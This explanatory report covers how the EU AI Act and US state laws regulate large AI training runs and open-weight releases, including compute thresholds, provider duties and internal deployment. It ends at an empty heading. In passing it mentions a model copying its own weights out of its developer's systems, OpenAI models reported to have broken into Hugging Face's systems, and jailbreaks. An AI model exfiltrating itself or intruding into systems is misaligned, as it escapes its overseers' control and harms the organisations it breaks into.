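# Regulating AI training runs and open model releases: the measures, their enforcement, and whether the EU or national governments should decide

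## What training runs and open releases are

A training run is the computation that turns a large body of data into a working AI model. In an open release, the developer publishes the finished model as a file that anyone can download. Governments have regulated both. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs to the government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for developers of large models and lightens some of them for developers who release their models openly. People disagree about whether governments should go further by licensing or capping training runs or by forbidding some releases.

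The models in question are neural networks, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Researchers also call weights parameters, and give a model's size as its number of parameters. An algorithm finds the weights during training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it.

### One model, from data to use

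The Swiss language model Apertus is a convenient example because its makers published nearly everything about it. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was developed.

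The team first gathered text in 1,811 languages, dropped web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and filtered out toxic passages and personal information. Pre-training, the long and costly stage, came next. The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely. The larger Apertus model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs) in Alps, a supercomputer that CSCS operates. Control is most concentrated at this stage, because the developers choose the data and the design, the computing centre allots the machines, and nobody else has a copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, explains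 that commercial developers work in much the same way. Some own their data centres, while others use the machines of a specialised computing company, which then has the role that CSCS had for Apertus.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues a text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The Apertus team fine-tuned its models on material in 149 languages to produce versions that can hold a conversation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation that pre-training does, and they knew of no case above about 14% apart from one small robotics model. Since then, developers have relied more heavily on the later stages of training, especially for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem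 in written steps before they answer, so these figures are a poor guide to the newest systems.

The Swiss institutions held the only copies of the weights until they uploaded them to Hugging Face, a public repository for models. Control then began to pass to other people. Artificialy, a company in the canton of Ticino, fine-tuned the smaller model for the canton, which uses the result for translation, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The original developers need no say in what Artificialy teaches the model or what text the canton gives it. A year after the launch, Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counted more than four million downloads. The number of users is lower, since one user may download a model many times, and no central register shows where the copies are or what people do with them. When CSCS (2026) and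 its partners released Apertus 1.5 in July, the old files on other people's machines stayed the same.

Anyone who holds the weights can undo a model's safety training with a little more training, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to harden their model, Apertus, against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They had removed unwanted material from the training data, and they left the defence against jailbreaks to whoever puts the model into service.

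### Counting the arithmetic

Lawmakers who want to single out large training runs need a measure of size. The usual one is training compute, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the total amount of arithmetic in the training run. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

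For language models there is a shortcut, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 has a simple origin. To predict one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. For the larger Apertus the sum is

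C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or what some 33,000 A100s could do in a week if they never dropped below top speed. The Apertus team's own estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher. (The shortcut ignores, among other things, operations that grow with the length of the passage the model takes in at once.) Either figure leaves Apertus below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes a model to carry systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

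The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A.X K2, a South Korean model, has 688 billion parameters but activates only 33 billion per token, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), so putting the full count into the formula would overstate the arithmetic about twentyfold. Whatever the model's design, developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the average fraction of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

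### Degrees of openness

Few developers publish as much as the Apertus team did. Bengio and colleagues lay out a scale of seven steps, from models that a company keeps to itself to models released with everything needed to rebuild them. Toward the closed end, people can use the model only through the company's service, which may be a website, an app, or a programming interface (API) that lets other firms' software send requests to the company's computers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model this way, with the customer supplying the examples and the company keeping the weights. In all these arrangements the developer can watch for abuse, cut off a user, or fix a fault for everyone at once.

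That ends when the weights can be downloaded, because each company that runs its own copy decides for itself what to monitor and whom to serve. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the day of release, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the weights take up 1.56 terabytes. They fit on an ordinary external hard drive, though running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. By that day, customers could already choose among seven sellers of access to K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

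Weights alone show little about how a model was trained. If the developer also publishes the training code and the data, or scripts that reassemble the data, outsiders can check what went into the model and, if they can afford the computing time, repeat the run. Apertus was released this way, as was BLOOM, an earlier model from the research collaboration BigScience, although BLOOM's licence restricts what people may do with it.

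Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open-source", which blurs these distinctions. In software, the term means that anyone may read the source code, use it for any purpose, change it and pass it on. A model can fall short of that because its developer withholds parts of it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases lack the training data or the full code, and they prefer "open-weight" for any model whose weights are public. A model can also fall short because its licence restricts its use. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that K3 came under a modified version of the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. Willison read the licence and found that it is no longer called a modified MIT licence. It requires a business that sells access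 to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3, if the business and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Willison added that Moonshot's own materials consistently call the model "open weight".

The AI Act reserves its lighter duties for models under a "free and open-source licence", so a developer's obligations can depend on a clause like Moonshot's.

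### Why lawmakers aim at training and release

Few organisations can pay for large training runs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they describe pre-training runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. That much hardware sits in large data centres. A government that wants to supervise these runs can therefore start with a short list of companies and sites, but no such list will ever exist for the people who use AI.

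Developers also plan the runs in advance. The developers of A.X K2 started from a schedule of about 70 days on 512 GPUs, calculated how much computation that allowed, and designed the model to fit, so they knew the size of the run before it began. EU lawmakers relied on this kind of planning when they required some developers to notify the Commission before training ends. Heim and Koessler add that the owner of the machines can check how much computation a customer has used without learning the customer's secrets, and that a rule tied to compute spares small developers because runs that use more compute cost more.

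Two developments weaken the case for focusing regulation on large training runs. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The other is decentralised training, which spreads a run over several data centres. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI projects now depend less on large, centralised computing facilities. But distillation requires a stronger model, which someone has to train first. Large runs therefore remain a point of control, though controlling them covers less of the development that follows than it used to.

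Lawmakers are interested in release for a different reason. It is the last moment when one organisation controls the weights. Before the upload, a regulator can demand tests or a delay from that organisation and enforce the demand. Afterwards the file cannot be recalled, and the regulator would have to make the same demand of everyone who has a copy.

The main alternative is to regulate what people do with a model, such as sorting job applications or advising patients, rather than the model itself. This allows more precise rules. The weights that help a Swiss canton translate its documents could also help someone write propaganda in a small language, a danger the Apertus team tested for by hand before release. A rule about training or release treats both uses alike because it applies before either has happened, while a rule about uses can permit the translation and punish the propaganda.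 But enforcing a rule about uses depends on finding the user. Hospitals and banks are easy to find and already supervised, whereas someone who runs a downloaded model at home with bad intentions has no reason to report it. The AI Act combines the approaches, with one set of duties for model developers and another for companies that build AI systems, the finished products that contain models.

### The European terms

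The EU has 27 member states. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds people and companies in every member state directly. A directive, by contrast, sets an aim that each country must write into its own law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as parts of many products. It has given this work to its AI Office. The Act also lets the Commission change certain details, including the compute threshold, by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council object.

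Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is the developer who uploads it, not the company that runs the repository. The Commission also considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, so duties that cover its whole life include the period before any customer has seen it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

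The Act can apply to Apertus even though Switzerland is not a member state, because the rules cover providers wherever they are based. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, but the Commission decides case by case. It would also have to find that a release by universities was a commercial activity. Artificialy is less likely to count as a provider. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. For the smaller Apertus model, a third is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original compute, which is about a thirtieth of that threshold.

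### What is in dispute

Lawmakers disagree about what to measure. Compute is easy to count, but the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and a model's abilities are an even less reliable guide to how dangerous it is. Lawmakers also disagree about whether to restrict open release, because the same download that lets a canton run its own translator is available to people whom no developer would have accepted as customers. Finally, they disagree about who should decide. The Commission already enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but it is unsettled how far a member state may act on its own if it finds those rules too weak or too strict.

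## When a training run falls under the law

A developer does not need the European Commission's permission to begin a training run, however large. The AI Act instead imposes duties on the provider of the resulting model, and these depend mainly on how much compute was used to train it. Above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission will usually treat the model as general-purpose, and the provider must produce documentation. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. The higher threshold is in the Act itself, while the lower one comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, document C(2025) 5045.

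### General-purpose models: the 10²³ test

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of tasks. Developers cannot easily check a model against this definition, so the European Commission added an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The threshold is based on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. That recital mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and developers use about 10²³ FLOP to train a model of that size.

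Training compute tracks model size only loosely. One model in the Commission's sample has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, because it was trained on less than a tenth as much text. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the smallest models in its original sample, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

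A model's abilities still take precedence over its training compute in determining whether it is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it produces text and was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither is one that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. A versatile model can be general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, covering the model's design, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. It must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but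 they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

### Systemic risk: the 10²⁵ presumption

Article 51 makes "high-impact capabilities" the test for systemic risk, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes it has such capabilities until the provider shows otherwise. The capability standard rises as the most advanced models improve, and the Commission accepts that capabilities that count as high-impact one year may not count later. The compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it by delegated act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

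Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting from the day the model reaches the threshold or the day the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. A large developer will probably know before the run begins, since it has to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run and, if the estimate is above 10²⁵, to notify the Commission then. A developer with a lower estimate must keep tracking the total during and after training. The notice states the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. Providers file it through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

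In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider must prove this, and its best evidence is benchmark results (or forecasts of them, if the model is unfinished) that place the model behind the leading ones. The Commission will also consider how far the run went past 10²⁵. It has ruled out the argument that the provider's safeguards remove the danger, because in its view a model that needs safeguards still carries the risk, and the provider would have to adopt them anyway.

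A provider must comply with the duties while the Commission considers its argument, however strong. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially.

The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, the quality of its data, its benchmark results and its reach. The Act presumes a wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users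 in the EU have access to the model. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons. Designation lets the Commission respond when a small training run produces a dangerous model, provided that someone notices the model.

Once a model carries systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluating the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
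- assessing and reducing systemic risks at EU level;
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office;
- protecting the model and the machines that hold it against attack and theft.

The Commission counts a serious security breach as an incident, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed measures. Those that don't follow it must explain what they do instead, and the AI Office is likely to send them more questions. Providers that release their models openly are not exempt at this level.

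All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) now gives 2028 as the year of full effect. The postponement applies to AI systems in high-risk uses and doesn't change the dates for general-purpose models.

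### Which computation counts

The two thresholds count computation differently. For the 10²³ test, a provider adds up only the computation that directly changes the weights. The 10²⁵ presumption uses a cumulative total of all the computation used before deployment to make the model more capable. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. The European Commission gives the example of a developer who has a model write 100 samples and keeps the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer could not have picked the ten without making the rest. The same reasoning seems to cover the many attempts that a reasoning model produces and learns from in the later stages of training, which makes the cumulative total much harder to work out than one would expect from the 6ND shortcut.

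Developers need not count the computation used for safety tests, for failed experiments that only informed their staff, for generating publicly available synthetic data, or for training helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during fine-tuning. In distillation, where a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, they may also leave out the stronger model's training. A developer can thus learn from a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and report only its own training, plus the computation used to generate the answers if it keeps them private. If that total stays under 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission can catch the new model only by designating it. A developer who starts from existing weights, however, must include the computation used to produce them.

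Every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may shorten a training run, but it does not reduce the number of operations counted.

### Two models and a fine-tune

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

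which is also the figure Meta published. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore nearly four times over the line for systemic risk, and an error of 30%, the most the Commission tolerates, would not bring it below. The run passed 10²⁵ FLOP about a quarter of the way through. Had today's rules applied, though, Meta could not have waited until then, because the planned size of the run already settled the matter. As an older model, Llama 3.1 405B falls under the 2027 deadline.

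DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the count is

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is a third of the threshold at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above that threshold. Later training stages would have had to use twice as much computation as pre-training for DeepSeek-V3 to reach it. The model is still a general-purpose model, at 33 times the indicative threshold for that category, and the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

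The 30% tolerance matters more for a model estimated to be just under the threshold. A provider could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Now suppose that a Dutch insurer downloads Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tunes all its weights on a billion tokens of its own claims files. The computation is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The insurer has used less than 0.01% of the original computation. Under the Commission's one-third rule, it would become a provider only if it used more than about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because both runs have the same number of parameters, the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. The insurer would need to train on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, far more text than any insurer owns.

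If it passed that threshold, it would take on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, because the Commission presumes that a heavily modified version of a high-impact model is also high-impact. For models without systemic risk, the new provider has to document only its changes and the data it added.

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original developer used, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about a quarter of the true one-third mark, so a modifier can face a stricter test because the original developer kept its figure secret.

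A large modification can also trigger the presumption of systemic risk. A firm that gave DeepSeek-V3 another 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training would become a provider, because it would have used more than a third of the model's original training compute (1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP). It would then have to add the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the original, and the total of 1.03 × 10²⁵ would trigger the presumption. The Commission admits that few modifications are this large today and calls the rule forward-looking. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed threshold instead. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, it would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new model once the fine-tuning passed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the size of the original.

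A company can also become the provider of a model it has barely modified. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model on the EU market, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells the product there anyway, the Commission treats the second firm as the provider.

### Duties during training

The Commission counts a model's life from the large pre-training run, so small experimental runs before that are not part of it. If the same provider later fine-tunes the model, the new version still counts as the same model, with updated documentation. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must assess risks and protect against theft throughout the model's life, and the AI Office encourages developers to talk to it informally during training.

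This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act until a model reaches the market or an AI system goes into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concludes that both pre-training and post-training fall outside the Act if they come before any deployment, internal or external. Taken literally, that would remove the duty to notify the Commission during training, which Article 52 plainly contains.

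The two provisions can be reconciled if a developer's duties depend on its plans for the model. A developer who intends to market the model must give the notice early, because Article 52 requires it, and once the model is on the market the Commission can ask how the developer handled risk from pre-training onward. A developer who trains a model as an experiment and then shelves it has no duties under either article. This reading gives effect to both articles, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively.

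### A model that never leaves the company

If a company in Munich trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a German data centre and lets only its own staff use it, whether the Act covers the model depends on whether that internal use counts as placing it on the market. Training in Germany is not enough to bring a model under the Act, and a model trained in Texas can be covered.

A model that the company uses purely for research falls fairly clearly outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

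Suppose instead that the model sorts job applications or writes the software that the company sells. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Screening applicants clearly affects their rights. Writing the software is probably essential to the product, though a company could argue that its programmers would manage without the model. Meeting either condition would make the company a provider, even if it had never had a customer for the model itself.

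The case is difficult if the model does neither and only drafts minutes and searches the company's files. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* exempts purely internal processes of this kind. But under its next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the Munich model, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is presumed to have systemic risk. The law firm Weil advises clients that internal use is generally out of scope unless it is essential to a service or affects individuals. That advice is sound for smaller models but doubtful for the largest, because of the word "always".

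*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary revised in May 2026, sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering internal deployment. The case against coverage starts with the wording of Article 2. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", a phrase that includes a provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing them on the market, although lawmakers could have used the broader phrase there too.

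Pistillo's most persuasive reply is that companies rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to an interface, files and other software, making it part of an AI system that they put into service. Under Recital 97, a provider who builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that it would be odd if the Act could cover a company's internal system when it contained a narrow model but not when it contained a far more capable general-purpose one, as the opposite reading implies.

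This argument relies heavily on a recital, which weakens it. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but do not let recitals override them, as Pistillo notes when discussing another provision. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption mostly would not protect an AI company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one. He borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which regulates small experiments under controlled conditions less strictly than work aimed at a product. By that standard, the exemption would cover a model trained to study how deception arises but not one used to improve the company's next release.

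The question has some urgency because AI companies use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public saw it, and Pistillo cites an estimate that the best internal models are now about two months ahead of the best public ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. A rule that applied only once a model had its first customer would not have covered that model at the time.

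The Act therefore covers the Munich company's model if it screens applicants, but not if it is kept for research. If the model only drafts minutes, the Commission has a reasonable argument that the Act covers it, but that argument might not succeed. A cautious company would notify the Commission, since giving notice takes little effort and failing to do so can bring a fine.

### The American thresholds

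American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They took it from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the order set the first compute threshold that any government put into effect. A company that trained or planned to train a model with more compute than this had to tell the federal government about the training and its security, who held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. The order did not require companies to reduce the risks they reported.

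California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute threshold but adds a revenue test. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report on each new model when it releases it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than 500 million dollars in the previous year must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A start-up with a model above the threshold but little revenue would therefore have to make these reports in California but would not need a plan. The AI Act has no revenue test, so Article 55 would apply to the same company in full.

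SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that stay in-house. It covers developers who train a model even if they never market it, and Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. If the Munich company had run its project in California at ten times the size, and had enough revenue, this requirement would apply whether or not using the model to draft minutes counted as a sale.

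California's higher threshold also leaves out models that the EU covers. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but it would have needed more than two and a half times as much computation to count as a frontier model in California.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. The legislature had first defined large developers by how much they spent on computation, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. It now uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the same $500 million revenue test. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

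## Whether training compute is a good measure of risk

The AI Act's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP makes sense only if models trained with more computation are, as a rule, more dangerous. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds with an argument that comes down to four premises:

- Models trained with more compute are generally more capable.
- More capable models can do more harm.
- Developers can work out the compute before a run begins, and outsiders can check the figure.
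- Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a threshold leaves small developers alone.

They conclude that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models a regulator should examine first, but they do not claim that it measures how dangerous a model is. They call it a "crude proxy" for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

### More compute, more ability

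A language model's errors in predicting the next token fall steadily as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this pattern for 231 language models. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Heim is one of its four authors, so it is not independent support for his earlier argument. Models usually become more useful as they get better at predicting text.

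The research institute Epoch AI has in effect tested how closely training compute tracks scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Many companies keep their training compute secret, so Epoch's researchers estimate it from a model's benchmark scores. They checked this method on models whose compute they already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so a model below the EU's threshold had scores typical of one above it.

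An average error of about two is small when training runs differ by factors of thousands. But the researchers fitted their curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family and did not apply the method to reasoning models, which may follow a different pattern. The test therefore supports the premise for models of about the same generation, built in similar ways.

Erben and colleagues found that training compute gives some guide to a model's performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any single one. This limits its usefulness in a law about systemic risk, because the harms lawmakers fear come from particular skills, such as breaking into computer systems.

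### Better algorithms

Developers get more out of the same compute every year, through better data, designs and training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, and a new model with it would be far below the threshold.

Nobody knows how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance is falling for the largest models, because measuring it would mean repeating very expensive runs. Indirect evidence suggests that it is falling fast. Epoch AI found that the price of using a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It also found that the performance of the most advanced models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Cheaper chips and competition explain some of the fall in price, so it is not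 a direct measure of the fall in training compute.

For a regulator, how steadily these gains come matters more than how fast. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that efficiency improves gradually, which would leave time to adjust the threshold. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

Even so, the most capable new models are likely to be among those trained with the most compute, because companies have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models instead of cheaper ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But a fixed compute threshold misses models that reach the same abilities a year or two later with much less compute.

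How serious this is depends on what lawmakers want a compute threshold to do. A threshold works well for alerting regulators early to new abilities, but poorly for finding every model that has a given ability. Erben and colleagues say the EU has not yet made clear which of these it wants.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation makes it even easier for followers to catch up. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned small models on high-quality synthetic data and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% correct, and the fine-tuning added only about 2% to the compute used in its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Previously, models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%.

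However, the small models had learned school mathematics and seem to lack the larger models' flexibility across subjects. The experiment dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at distillation. It still suggests that copying a chosen skill takes far fewer resources than copying general ability, which is a concern if the chosen skill is dangerous.

It would be hard to fix this by adding the stronger model's training compute to the student's total, as Erben and colleagues explain, and the Commission's guidelines do not do so. A dataset does not show which model wrote it, and the same data can be used to train many later models. UltraFeedback, a dataset that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer, draws on 17 different models, and the companies behind many of them have never disclosed their compute. Even if they all did, nobody knows how to work out how much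 of the 17 models' training compute to count towards a student's total. Regulators will therefore have to examine what distilled models can do to find the dangerous ones.

### Computation at the time of use

A finished model can also do better if it uses more computation when answering, for example by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or producing a hundred answers from which another program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds in the AI Act and in Biden's former executive order don't count this computation. It suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a hundredfold difference would be enough to move a model from well above the EU's threshold to well below it.

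Whether computation counts as training compute depends on when it happens. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move in those games and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from the move, so searching took more than 500 times as much computation as learning. They would count all of it as training compute because the results of the search shaped the weights. If a user makes a finished model search equally hard for an answer, that computation does not count as training compute.

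Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models use more computation to answer, but their developers also give them extra training, which the EU includes in its total. The index therefore shows that factors other than the size of the pre-training run have become important, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from computation at the time of use.

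Erben and colleagues leave the computation used to run a model out of their proposed total because its users decide the amount. That is reasonable, since a developer cannot report a number that its customers will determine later. But the researchers accept that extra computation during use may let relatively small models reach advanced abilities, and a training threshold would miss those models. Because ability depends partly on this computation, a model has no single level of ability. A well-funded group can get more from the same weights than an ordinary user can, and a safety test that uses little computation may miss abilities that the group would find.

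### From ability to harm

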